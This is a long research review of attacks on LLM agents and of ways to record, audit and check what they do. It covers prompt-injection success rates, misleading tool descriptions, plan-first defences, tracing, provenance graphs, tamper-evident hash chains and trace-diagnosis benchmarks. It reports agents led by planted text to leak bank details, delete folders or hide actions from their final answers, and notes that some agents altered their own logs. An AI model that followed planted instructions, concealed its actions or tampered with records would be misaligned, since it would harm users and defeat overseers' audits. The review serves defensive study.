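The contest's 15 coding scenarios cover unauthorised code execution best. In these, an agent works on a software project and the attacker wants it to run a particular command or change particular files. Attempts succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that call other tools and 3.1% for agents that operate a screen. The coding rate includes inserted backdoors as well as executed commands. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they were built from real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training.

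*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that Maloyan and colleagues attacked commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. This is compatible with the contest's much lower rate, which includes every failed draft of an attack. Most of the contest's successful attacks also had to pass the check on the final answer.

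AgentDojo tests data leakage with goals such as forwarding a security code from the user's inbox. In 2024, attacks with goals this sensitive rarely succeeded. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted text on five models that generate compliance documents. Attacks meant to extract information succeeded in 2% of trials with Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% with GPT-4o. The test measured what a model writes into a document, not whether an agent would email a file to a stranger. Attacks meant to falsify the documents succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o, which is a concern if an auditor later relies on those documents.

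The unrequested health-record entry is one case of tool misuse, and a tool's own description can also cause misuse. Since the harness includes these descriptions in the prompt, anyone who supplies a tool can put instructions in front of the model before it calls any tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) tested three kinds of misleading description. Two of them succeeded in more than 70% of runs, either by changing how the agent used a harmless tool or by drawing it towards the attacker's tool. Each kind was tested in only ten runs, so the true rates could be much lower or higher. The success measure also doesn't depend on whether the agent completed the user's task or what it said at the end.

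Tests like AgentDojo plant text only in what a tool returns, so they don't cover attacks in tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025) moved the same type of attack into tool descriptions and found that it succeeded much less often, so a model's resistance in one place doesn't reliably predict its resistance in the other. If a log includes every tool call and result but not the descriptions the model read, an attack through a misleading description would look like the agent misusing a tool for no apparent reason.

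### What the request, the answer and the trace could reveal

None of these experiments directly compares three detectors on the same runs, one that sees only the user's request, one that sees only the final answer and one that sees the full trace, so they don't measure how accuracy differs among them. Their designs do set limits on what a detector could achieve from the request alone or the final answer alone.

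Take the user's request first. AgentDojo runs the same user task with and without an attack, and the wording of the request is identical in both. A detector that reads only the request must treat the two runs alike. If it flags a share *p* of the attacked runs, it also flags the same share *p* of the matching harmless ones:

share of attacks caught − share of false alarms = *p* − *p* = 0

It does no better than guessing against planted text, however good its model is. It might, though, catch a harmful request that the clerk typed.

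Lee and colleagues' rates imply that, under the new attack, the final answer disclosed the planted action in 20% of the successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53% of those on GPT-4o-mini. A detector that reads only the final answer could therefore catch roughly these shares at most. The full trace contains the planted call in every successful case, because an attack counts as successful only if the agent makes that call. But Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can effectively inspect such long logs, and they leave open whether monitoring the full reasoning would catch attacks that the final answer conceals.

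The closest thing to a measured comparison is between two of the defences that Lee and colleagues tested. One scans incoming text for planted instructions, and the other blocks any proposed tool call that doesn't serve the user's request. On three of the four models, the new attack succeeded less often under the tool-call check than under the text scanner. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, the success rates were 4.0% and 9.1%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the order reversed, with 20.2% succeeding under the tool-call check and 6.6% under the scanner. The published rates don't include how often either defence blocked a harmless step, so they don't show which is more accurate. The tool-call check also didn't make the remaining attacks easier to notice. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 89% of the attacks that got past it were covert.

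### Fixing the plan before reading

Another approach is to give the agent fewer choices, so that there is less to detect. In a plan-first design, the agent decides on its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any text that an outsider could have written. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems, CaMeL and FIDES. In both, the model first writes a program to carry out the task. Ordinary security software can then analyse which steps the program takes and where each piece of data goes.

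For the invoice run, the program might fetch this month's invoices, extract the amounts, add them up and email the sum to an address from the company's directory. Text in an invoice could still make an amount wrong, but it couldn't add a second email. An auditor could also easily spot any departure from the plan, because it would be written down before the run. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the approach assumes tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". It is less suited to an agent that works through clicks and keystrokes.

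The drawback is that fixed plans can fail. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent often has to replan to be useful. Its example is an agent that must fetch sales figures from a billing service whose address has changed since the plan was made. An agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failing call indefinitely, while a useful one would look up the new address. Repairing software is even harder to plan in advance, because each test result determines what to do next. The invoice run has the same problem. Nobody knew that three invoices would be scans, so a fixed plan would either stop at them or send finance a total that left them out.

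Designers could write exceptions into the plan, such as "if an invoice has no readable text, run the text-recognition tool", but Xiang and colleagues argue that designers can foresee only a few such cases. Each exception also gives outsiders some influence, since a supplier could deliberately send a scan to make the agent take that branch.

Fixed permission rules have similar problems. Xiang and colleagues discuss a CaMeL rule for AgentDojo's bank that allows a payment only if the user supplied the recipient. The rule would block a legitimate request to pay a bill if the account details came from the bill itself. It could also allow an overpayment to the right person. If the user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a planted web page could raise the amount without changing the recipient.

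Xiang and colleagues support this argument with worked examples but don't measure how many tasks an agent would fail if its plan were fixed. AgentDojo would be a poor place to measure this, because they report that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require a change of plan or permissions. An agent that failed only those six would lose about six percentage points. The loss could be far larger in debugging, which routinely requires replanning. A plan-first design may therefore appear to lose little performance on AgentDojo mainly because the tasks are predictable.

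Xiang and colleagues propose allowing replanning but restricting what can influence it. When the agent proposes a change to its plan, a second model decides whether the change serves the user's request. That model receives a structured description of the change, never the raw email or web page, so planted text is less likely to influence its decision. A person decides any cases that remain ambiguous. Xiang and colleagues accept that this gives no complete guarantee and aim to make attacks harder to carry out successfully. The approach could also help detect misuse, because each change of plan would leave a short record of what changed and who or what approved it.

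### From test rates to working systems

All these rates are conditional on an attack taking place. For planted text, the chance that a run contains concealed misuse is a product of three factors:

P(concealed misuse) = P(planted text) × P(success, given planted text) × P(silent answer, given success)

The experiments estimate the last two and set the first to one. For Lee and colleagues' new attack on Qwen3-235B, the product of the last two is 36%. If one invoice run in 10,000 contained such an attack, about 4 runs in 100,000 would involve concealed misuse. If one in 100 did, the figure would be about 4 in 1,000. The experiments provide no evidence for either assumption, so they can't show how common misuse is in practice.

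The other two factors may also change outside the laboratory. AgentDojo's bank and inbox are simulations with invented data, and in some of the contest's scenarios a language model made up the tools' replies. A real payment service might reject the transfer or ask the clerk to confirm it. However, testing with known attacks can also make a defence look much better than it is. Kurakin and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, which raised attack success rates against twelve published defences from nearly zero to over 90% by adapting the attacks to each one.

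Nearly all of this evidence also concerns planted text. An insider who asks outright for the bank details, or an agent that approves an invoice to produce a complete total, involves no planted instruction. Researchers would need separate experiments to find out how often the final answer conceals the agent's actions in such cases.

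## How agent activity is recorded, linked and protected

A company investigating a suspicious email sent by its agent has only the records it decided to collect beforehand, unlike the researchers in the planted-text experiments. Those records help if they contain the relevant detail, if someone can connect them to each other and to the original request, and if nobody has altered them.

### Application tracing

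In application tracing, the harness or a library attached to it records each operation as a span. When the clerk submits the invoice request, the library creates an identifier for the trace and opens a first span for the agent's run. It opens another span each time the harness calls the model or a tool. Each new span gets its own identifier, the trace identifier, and the identifier of its parent (the span that led to it). The library adds start and end times and descriptive fields, then sends the finished span to a store. If a tool runs on another company's server, the harness can pass the trace and parent identifiers with the request so the server can attach its own spans to the same trace. The store rebuilds the run as a tree by following the parent links.

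Developers need common field names to compare spans from different agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does, provides a set in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, with separate types of span for calling a model, retrieving documents and executing a tool. These conventions and the related ones in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are not final and have the status "Development". The project has since moved them to a separate repository, according to its notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, wrote in August 2026 that the new repository was still at the same stage. OpenTelemetry also asks developers of existing tracing software to keep using the older version of the conventions until users choose the newer one, so two agents in one company may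 use different names for the same field.

Suppose the agent makes the mistake described earlier and emails a spreadsheet of suppliers' bank details to an outside bookkeeping firm. Under the conventions, the tool call would produce a record like this one, with invented values:

| Field | Value | In the default record? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | a41f… | Yes |
| Span identifier | 09c2… | Yes |
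| Parent span identifier | 5be7… (the agent's run) | Yes |
| Start and end | 14:32:07.110 to 14:32:07.840 | Yes |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `send_email` | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_58` | Yes, if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Recipient, subject, text, attached spreadsheet | No |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | "Sent" | No |

The default record would look the same if the agent had correctly emailed the total to finance. The company would learn that the agent sent an email at 14:32 but would need the mail log to find out who received it. Unless the user opts in, OpenTelemetry leaves out the arguments and results, along with system instructions, user messages and model outputs, on the grounds that such text is sensitive and often large.

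The list of tools available to the model is also optional, and OpenTelemetry advises against including it by default because of its size. The default record of a tool call can include that tool's description, but a misleading description of a tool the model never calls would not appear in the trace.

Some spans may never reach the store. Automatic tracing doesn't cover every tool, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing calls by hand. Operators can also keep only a sample of traces to save money. If a company keeps one in ten at random, the trace of a single leak has a 90% chance of being discarded.

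### Reasoning, method calls and outside effects

Ordinary tracing was designed for programs that don't write out reasons for what they do. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a logging system for agents that divides events into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to the agent's own functions, with a summary of the arguments, the result and the duration. The cognitive surface covers prompts, model outputs and any reasoning or plans in them. The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems such as websites, databases and files.

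For the misdirected email, an operational record would show that the agent's email function started and finished. A cognitive record might contain a sentence in which the model mistakes the bookkeeping firm for the finance department. A contextual record would show the request to the mail service. Each record has a unique identifier, a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so an investigator can link the three.

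AgentTrace wraps the agent's functions in code when the program starts, without changes to the agent's own code. The wrapper records that a function has begun, runs it, and then records the result or the error. AgentTrace saves operational and cognitive records to a local file and can also export them as OpenTelemetry spans. It exports contextual records mainly as spans.

AgentTrace can log reasoning only if the model's provider returns it in readable form, so it would get little from Codex, which receives a summary and an encrypted block. AlSayyad and colleagues designed it so that a logging failure never stops the agent. This keeps work such as invoice processing going, but it also means the agent can act without being recorded. They describe the overhead as low but report no measurements.

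### Recording beneath the application

In an earlier example, the agent ran a small program that came with a supplier's invoice. An application trace would contain the call that started the program, perhaps with the text of the command. If the program then read the clerk's address book and connected to an unknown server, the trace would not contain these actions because they do not pass through the harness. They would still pass through the operating system, which handles files and network connections for every program on the computer.

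*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records at this level. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of these programs records new processes, opened files and network connections. It also tracks which process started which, so it can follow everything the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and ignore the computer's other activity.

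System events don't reveal intent. A script that copies bank details into a spreadsheet performs the same file operations whether the clerk requested the spreadsheet or the agent followed an instruction in an invoice. AgentSight therefore also captures the messages between the agent and the model, where the computer's encryption software holds them in readable form. It links a model's response to later system events using three clues: whether the agent started the process, whether the event came within a fraction of a second of the response, and whether the same file name, address or command appears in both. A second language model then assesses from the combined record whether the actions fit the task.

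In one staged test, planted web text made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight collected 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. This was a single case study, so it gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with AgentSight, so the paper's claim that the overhead is under 3% is true only of the average. The 4.9% increase was about one second on a 23-second task. A model's response time can vary by more than that between runs, so the true overhead is uncertain. The figures also exclude the overhead of running the second model.

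AgentSight covers only the computer it runs on. It would show that the agent sent a request to the invoice store, but not what the store's server did next.

### Which request did an action belong to?

Matching events by time works badly when an agent does two jobs at once. Suppose the clerk starts the invoice run at 14:00 and a minute later asks the same agent to send this quarter's supplier list to the bookkeeping firm. The logs show four events under the clerk's account: the agent reads the invoices, reads the supplier records, emails finance, and emails the firm with an attachment. The last email is ordinary work if it belongs to the second request but a leak if it belongs to the first, and its timing fits both equally well.

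Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that better analysis can't solve this problem in general. Let *E* be the recorded events, *R* the recorded causal links between them, such as parent links, and *a* the details of each event, such as its time, account and tool. Let *M* be the true assignment of events to requests. Ordinary logging produces

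F(E, R, a, M) = (E, R, a)

because it leaves *M* out. Two different assignments, *M* and *M′*, can therefore produce exactly the same logs, and nobody can work back from the logs to the right one. With two requests and *n* events, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide the events so that each request gets at least one. That is 14 ways for four events and over a million for 20. Common sense rules most of them out, and so may the content of the emails if the company kept it. The proof applies when the remaining details don't settle which request an event belongs to.

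A trace identifier links an agent's steps only while the work stays in one trace. The agent may read from several systems in parallel, retry a failed step later or start a sub-agent in different software, and each of these can begin a new trace. A session identifier has the same weakness, since one request can lead to several sessions with no record of how they are related.

Mishra and Sharad's solution is to record *M* when the action happens. A gateway between the agent and its tools creates an identifier for each delegation and ties it to the authenticated person who made the request. It then attaches the identifier to every tool call made under that delegation. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a link to its parent. An investigator can then use one search to retrieve everything that followed from the clerk's 14:00 request across all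 the connected systems. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, such as "read" and "share". If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unassigned, so the investigator can tell a gap in the records from an action that nobody delegated.

The main test of the idea used simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. When agents read from several systems in parallel, a typical request was split across 35 unconnected pieces of trace, and grouping events by trace recovered only 6% of its events. When agents often had to retry, a typical request was split across 55 pieces, and grouping recovered only 4%. In a third case, with several cooperating agents, each request happened to produce one connected trace, so grouping by trace usually worked.

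Methods that used time windows recovered all the events of a typical request, but this measure doesn't count events that a method wrongly includes. A window wide enough to cover both of the clerk's requests would recover every event from the invoice run but also include events from the supplier mailing. The gateway was bound to score perfectly on the calls it covered, because the test used its identifiers as the correct answers. The simulation shows how badly the alternatives can fail, but gives no independent evidence of the gateway's accuracy in a real company.

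In a small deployment with real tool calls, the identifiers and other new fields increased the size of a record from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at production scale. The gateway can't record an action that bypasses it, and a delegation identifier doesn't show what the person wanted. If planted text caused the email to the bookkeeping firm, the record would still correctly link that email to the clerk's invoice request.

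### Which input led to an action?

An investigator needs a record of provenance to find the planted text. In a provenance graph, inputs, model outputs, stored memories and actions are points, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first fed into the second. The investigator starts from the harmful action and follows the arrows backwards. In the invoice run, the path might lead from the email to the spreadsheet, then to a decision to include bank details, and then to the text of one invoice.

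Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, define such a graph as

B = (A, V, E, α)

where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the points, *E* the arrows and α a function that attaches security details, such as whether a source is trusted or whether a user confirmed an action. Some points stand for things that exist before the run, including the model, the tools and long-term memory. Others stand for what happens during it, such as a goal, a decision or a tool result. An audit rule has four parts: a starting point, a search backwards for the source, a search forwards for the consequences, and the conditions that make the whole path a violation.

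Tests of the graph used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5 as the model. In one scenario, an attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its own working folder. The graph linked the deletion to the saved rule, and the rule to the attacker's original message, across the two sessions. The other three scenarios involved a malicious add-on, a message altered on its way between agents, and an agent that passed a false claim of authority to another.

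Li and colleagues could reconstruct all four attacks from the graph. However, they staged the scenarios around the same list of risks they had used to write the rules. They don't report how often the rules would miss an attack or flag harmless work, or how much the recording slows the agent down. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the collected data.

An arrow in the graph can be strong or weak evidence that one item influenced another. When the agent deletes a folder with a command that matches a stored memory word for word, the evidence is strong. When the prompt contains 43 invoices and the agent then writes an email, an arrow from each invoice to the email shows only that the invoice was in the prompt. The graph would narrow the search to those 43 invoices. To find which one led to the email, an investigator might look for a distinctive detail that appears in both an invoice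 and the email, as Kekatos and colleagues did with account numbers, or rerun the task without a particular invoice.

### Records of what the harness changed

A log may include every tool call but omit the step where the harness removed a rule from the prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording every transfer of information between the agent's prompt, its session history, its long-term memory and the outside world. It identifies eight kinds of transfer, including tool calls, delegation, compaction, memory writes and rollback, in which the harness returns the agent to an earlier state after something goes wrong.

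When the agent's history is compacted into a summary, the record lists which of the user's rules and which identifiers survived, and points to an archived copy of the full history. If compaction at 14:20 had dropped the company's ban on emailing outsiders, an auditor could see that the agent no longer had the rule when it sent the email at 14:32.

A memory write needs a record of where the saved text came from and how far to trust it. Suppose a supplier's invoice mentions new bank details and the agent saves them. If the agent later condenses its memories and drops the source, it may treat the unverified details as fact and pay the wrong account the next month. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

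Rollback is harder to record because it can be incomplete. The harness may restore the files but can't recall a sent email. The model's server may also keep intermediate calculations from the abandoned steps in its key-value cache, and these can affect later outputs even though the text is gone from the prompt. In one cited experiment, leftover calculations changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases. The rollback record should therefore list the effects that the harness could not undo and identify the restored files, history, memory and cache. If the clerk approves one payment and the harness then rolls back and retries, the agent could make the payment twice under a single approval. To prevent this, Shah and Kathrotia count how often the agent has used each approval and keep the count outside the prompt, where the rollback doesn't change it.

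They tested their system on 240 artificial runs. Half were harmless, and the other half had a deliberately introduced fault, with 20 runs for each of six types of fault, such as a rule lost in compaction, a reused approval or an incomplete rollback.

| Records available | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
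| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, exact and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The exact checks, which compare identifiers and text without using a model, missed only cases in which compaction lost a rule by paraphrasing it. The ordinary spans produced many false alarms because they contained no approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that link each output to its inputs, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

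These results come from controlled tests in which Shah and Kathrotia injected faults that their new fields were designed to reveal. Very high scores are therefore unsurprising, and the comparison with ordinary spans isn't neutral. The absence of false alarms in 120 harmless runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if those runs were typical of real work, a true false-alarm rate of 2.5% would produce none about one time in 20.

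The measured overhead was small. Records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for most transfers and 82 for compaction. A run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. These figures exclude the archived text and the extra model calls that some checks need. Agents that work through a screen need much more storage, because the screenshots from 1,000 transfers take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

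### Detecting altered records

Some agents that could write to their own records have altered them, so Shah and Kathrotia keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify. They also link the records in a hash chain, which helps an auditor detect changes by anyone who gains access to the store.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a different fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Number the log records e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and start from a fixed value h₀. Each link in the chain is then

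hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where *H* is the hash function, eᵢ the current record and hᵢ₋₁ the previous fingerprint. Since each fingerprint depends on the one before, the last one depends on every record in the log.

Suppose e₂ records the email to the bookkeeping firm and someone changes the recipient to the finance department. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a value for h₂ that differs from the stored one. If that person also replaced h₂, the mismatch moves to h₃, because the stored h₃ was calculated from the old h₂. Deleting or reordering records also causes a mismatch. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate h₂ and every fingerprint after it.

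The owner of the log, or anyone else with full control of the store, can change e₂, recalculate all the fingerprints from h₂ onwards, and present a new chain that passes every check. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this case from the threats they address. The auditor can detect the change only with a copy of an old fingerprint that the owner couldn't change.

An outside witness can keep that copy. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to an independent firm every hour, a rebuilt chain won't match the fingerprints the firm holds. Unless the witness cooperated, the company could then rewrite undetected only the records made since it last sent a fingerprint. The witness doesn't need to see any invoices or emails, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the text behind it. Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, which can publish such fingerprints on a public ledger so that many people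 can act as witnesses. In artificial tests, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records, and added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

Neither the chain nor the witness can show that a record is missing if it was never written. If the harness never logs the email, the next record becomes e₂, the harness calculates h₂ from it, and the chain is valid. Neither check detects a record that was false when it was written, either. To find a missing entry, the auditor has to compare the log with an independent source, such as the mail server's records. This is one reason to collect data from both the application and the operating system, even though much of it overlaps.

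### The privacy cost of keeping the text

Message text and tool arguments are the most useful records for explaining a leak, but they are also the ones a company has most reason not to store. A full trace of the invoice run would contain the bank details of 43 suppliers. Security staff without access to those details in the accounts system could read them in the log, and so could anyone who broke into it.

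Full traces can also contain the same text many times. Because the history grows with every model call, a system that saves the whole input each time saves the early invoices again and again. Suppose a run makes 100 model calls and each adds 2 kilobytes to the history. Saving every input takes

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 kilobytes

or about 50 times the 200 kilobytes needed for one copy.

OpenTelemetry describes three options for handling an agent's instructions, inputs and outputs. The default is not to store them. A company can instead put the text directly in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers most suitable for systems still in testing, or where the storage meets any applicable privacy rules. For working systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the text in separate storage and putting only a reference in the span. The operations team can then check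 timings and errors without needing permission to read the invoices.

AgentSight is less private than default spans because it relies on capturing the agent's exchanges with the model. Mishra and Sharad's gateway doesn't need prompts or the content of documents, although a list of who opened which files can still reveal a lot. Fingerprints can also reveal the data they were made from. Account numbers, for example, are few enough that someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible one and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest adding a secret key to the calculation, which prevents this unless the key leaks.

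A company can also store only the fingerprint of a text in the hash chain and keep the text elsewhere. It could then delete the text after a few months without breaking the chain. The auditor could still verify that the record existed, but could no longer read it. Long-term memory limits how soon the company can delete the text. Shah and Kathrotia hold that if an agent still uses a memory from last year's session, the company has to keep the relevant part of that session for as long as the memory exists.

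### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Measured cost | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application spans, default settings | Order, timing and names of model and tool calls | Message text, tool arguments, actions of programs the agent starts | No figure reported | Low |
| Application spans with text, or AgentTrace | Prompts, arguments, results, readable reasoning | Encrypted reasoning, most actions of programs the agent starts | No figure reported | High |
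| Operating-system recording with model messages | Processes, files, connections, exchanges with the model | Activity on other companies' servers | Tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer | High |
| Delegation identifiers | Which request and person each action belongs to | Intent, actions that bypass the gateway | 247 bytes per event; under 0.3 ms for 95% of calls | Moderate |
| Provenance graph | Possible paths from an input to an action | Proof that the input caused the action, unrecorded steps | No figure reported | Usually high, since it needs inputs and context |
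| State-change records | Lost rules, sources of memories, incomplete rollbacks | Transfers outside the harness | About 524 bytes and 12 to 82 microseconds per record, without model-based checks | Moderate; high with archived text |
| Hash chain with an outside witness | Changes to records made before the last deposit | Records never written, records false from the start | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Low for the witness |

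A company can adopt these measures in stages. Shah and Kathrotia recommend starting with records of tool calls, including their arguments, approvals and times, then adding labels for the source of each text, then records of compaction and memory, and finally records of rollback. In the invoice run, the first step would give the company evidence of all three harms: the command that started the supplier's program, the recipient of the spreadsheet, and an invoice approval that the clerk never requested. The company would also need source labels to find out whether a line in an invoice had prompted any of these actions.

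## How well people and models find problems in traces

Even a complete and unaltered trace is of little use if investigators can't find the fault in it. Researchers can test this skill separately from record-keeping by giving a person or a language model the whole record of a run and asking what went wrong. The best-known tests use traces from agents that failed at an ordinary task. In newer ones, the reader judges whether an agent broke a rule, which is closer to detecting misuse.

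### Two collections of failed runs

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents that either answered questions by searching for information or fixed bugs in software projects. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors, about 5.7 per trace, and recorded each one's category and location. The categories cover faulty reasoning, technical problems such as a failed login, and poor planning such as repeating the same tool call. About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or failures to follow an instruction. Deshpande and colleagues provoked some errors in the software runs by adding constraints, such as a limit on the length of the agent's output.

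Eight models, all now old, looked for the same errors. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the search traces and 5.0% on the software traces when it had to get both the category and the location right. For location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. The location scores are more relevant to misuse, because someone investigating a leak needs to find the step but doesn't need its exact category.

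Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and three of the eight models couldn't take in the full software traces. Those averaged about 617,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest trace in the collection had 7.5 million. Nearly all the models also scored zero at recognising context-handling failures, in which an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. These resemble the failures that Chen produced by compacting an agent's history, so such models might also have missed that an agent had forgotten a rule.

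The annotations used as the answer key may account for some of the low scores. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that annotators sometimes marked an error in the tool's span and sometimes in the model's, even for related problems. The marked span isn't always where the error began, and sometimes the annotator's written reason contradicts the text of the span. A model could therefore lose points for correctly tracing an error to its origin.

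Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*: when a team of agents fails, which agent caused the failure, and at which step? Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, is hand-designed, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

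The study compared three ways for a model to read a log: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly picking the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, as simple averages over both types of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
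| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Different methods scored best at naming the agent and at naming the step. For naming the step, the best method was only slightly better than guessing, and reading the whole log at once was worse than guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, the scores of all three methods fell to nearly zero. Two models built for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, didn't consistently do better than GPT-4o. These models are old, so neither dataset's first scores show how well current models would do.

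### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

Only one agent acts at each step in these systems, so anyone who names the right step has also named the right agent. Naming the right agent doesn't identify the step, because a log may have a hundred steps divided among a handful of agents. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so a reader could sometimes name the right agent just by blaming that one every time.

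The definition of the decisive step causes a further difficulty. Take a run r, and let Z(r) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let r⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run as it would have gone if the agent had acted correctly at step t and the later steps had followed from that. The decisive step is then

t* = the earliest t for which Z(r) = 1 and Z(r⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The log contains r but not r⁽ᵗ⁾, so to find t*, the reader has to work out how a run that never took place would have ended. Agents often make several mistakes in one run, and the reader must judge which would have made the run fail. The three experts who labelled the dataset found this hard and marked between 15% and 30% of their first answers as uncertain.

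An investigator may not need to know the exact step. On Magentic-One's logs, the whole-log method identified it in about 4% of cases but came within five steps of it in 43%. A guess that close leaves at most 11 steps to check, even in a log of 100. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined two methods, first identifying the agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised exact matches to 12.3% but used almost nine times as many tokens as the whole-log method.

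### When the agent succeeds at its task

Diagnosing a failure and detecting misuse both require following a long record and connecting a late action with an early cause. But someone diagnosing a failure already knows that the run went wrong. If the agent in the invoice run leaks the bank details but sends the right total, Z(r) is 0, so by the definition above the run has no decisive step.

One could redefine Z(r) as 1 whenever the run did harm. The formula would then identify the earliest step at which a correct action would have prevented the leak, perhaps the one where the agent put the bank details in the spreadsheet. But the reader would first have to notice the harm, and for that they would need to know what the company had authorised, which a trace may not contain.

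Misuse can also be harder to spot than ordinary errors. A badly formatted tool call is usually recognizable as a mistake, and nobody has tried to disguise it. An email to the wrong recipient may be correctly formatted, and an attacker may have wanted it to look routine. A model that does badly on TRAIL or Who&When would probably also struggle to explain misuse in a long trace, but good scores on both don't guarantee that a model will notice misuse.

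### Checking old runs against new rules

Suppose that after a leak the company adopts a rule that agents must never email an address the user didn't mention, and it wants to know whether any agent did so last year. The direct method is to have a model check every stored trace against the new rule, then reread them all for each later rule. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method. One model reads each trace once and writes a short factual account of it, called a ledger, without being given any of the rules. A second model later checks each rule using only the ledger.

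The study used 900 recorded runs. A third came from SHADE-Arena, a collection of simulated tasks in which some agents also carry out a harmful side task. These traces had a median length of 27,800 tokens. The rest came from the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, with median lengths of about 3,600 and 3,700 tokens. Scripts used the tool results to determine whether each run broke each rule. The main ledgers were chronological accounts in plain prose, with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters both wrote and checked the ledgers.

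The checking model gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Nagarajan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen violating run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They found the ledger significantly more accurate than rereading with the same model on four of the eight sets of rules, and detected no difference on the other four.

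The rules that combine several facts are the most relevant to misuse, since the earlier examples of harm combined ordinary steps. On SHADE-Arena's four rules of this kind, the ledger scored 0.777. Rereading the trace scored 0.706 with the same model and 0.713 with a 31-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from one rule, which forbids emailing anyone the user didn't mention. On that rule, the ledger scored 0.840 and rereading with the same model scored 0.591.

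Nagarajan and colleagues also measured how many violations each method caught at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which an AUC doesn't show. They set thresholds meant to allow false alarms on at most 10% of compliant runs. For the rules that combine facts, the ledger caught 60% of violations, while rereading caught 45% with the larger model and 6% with the smaller one.

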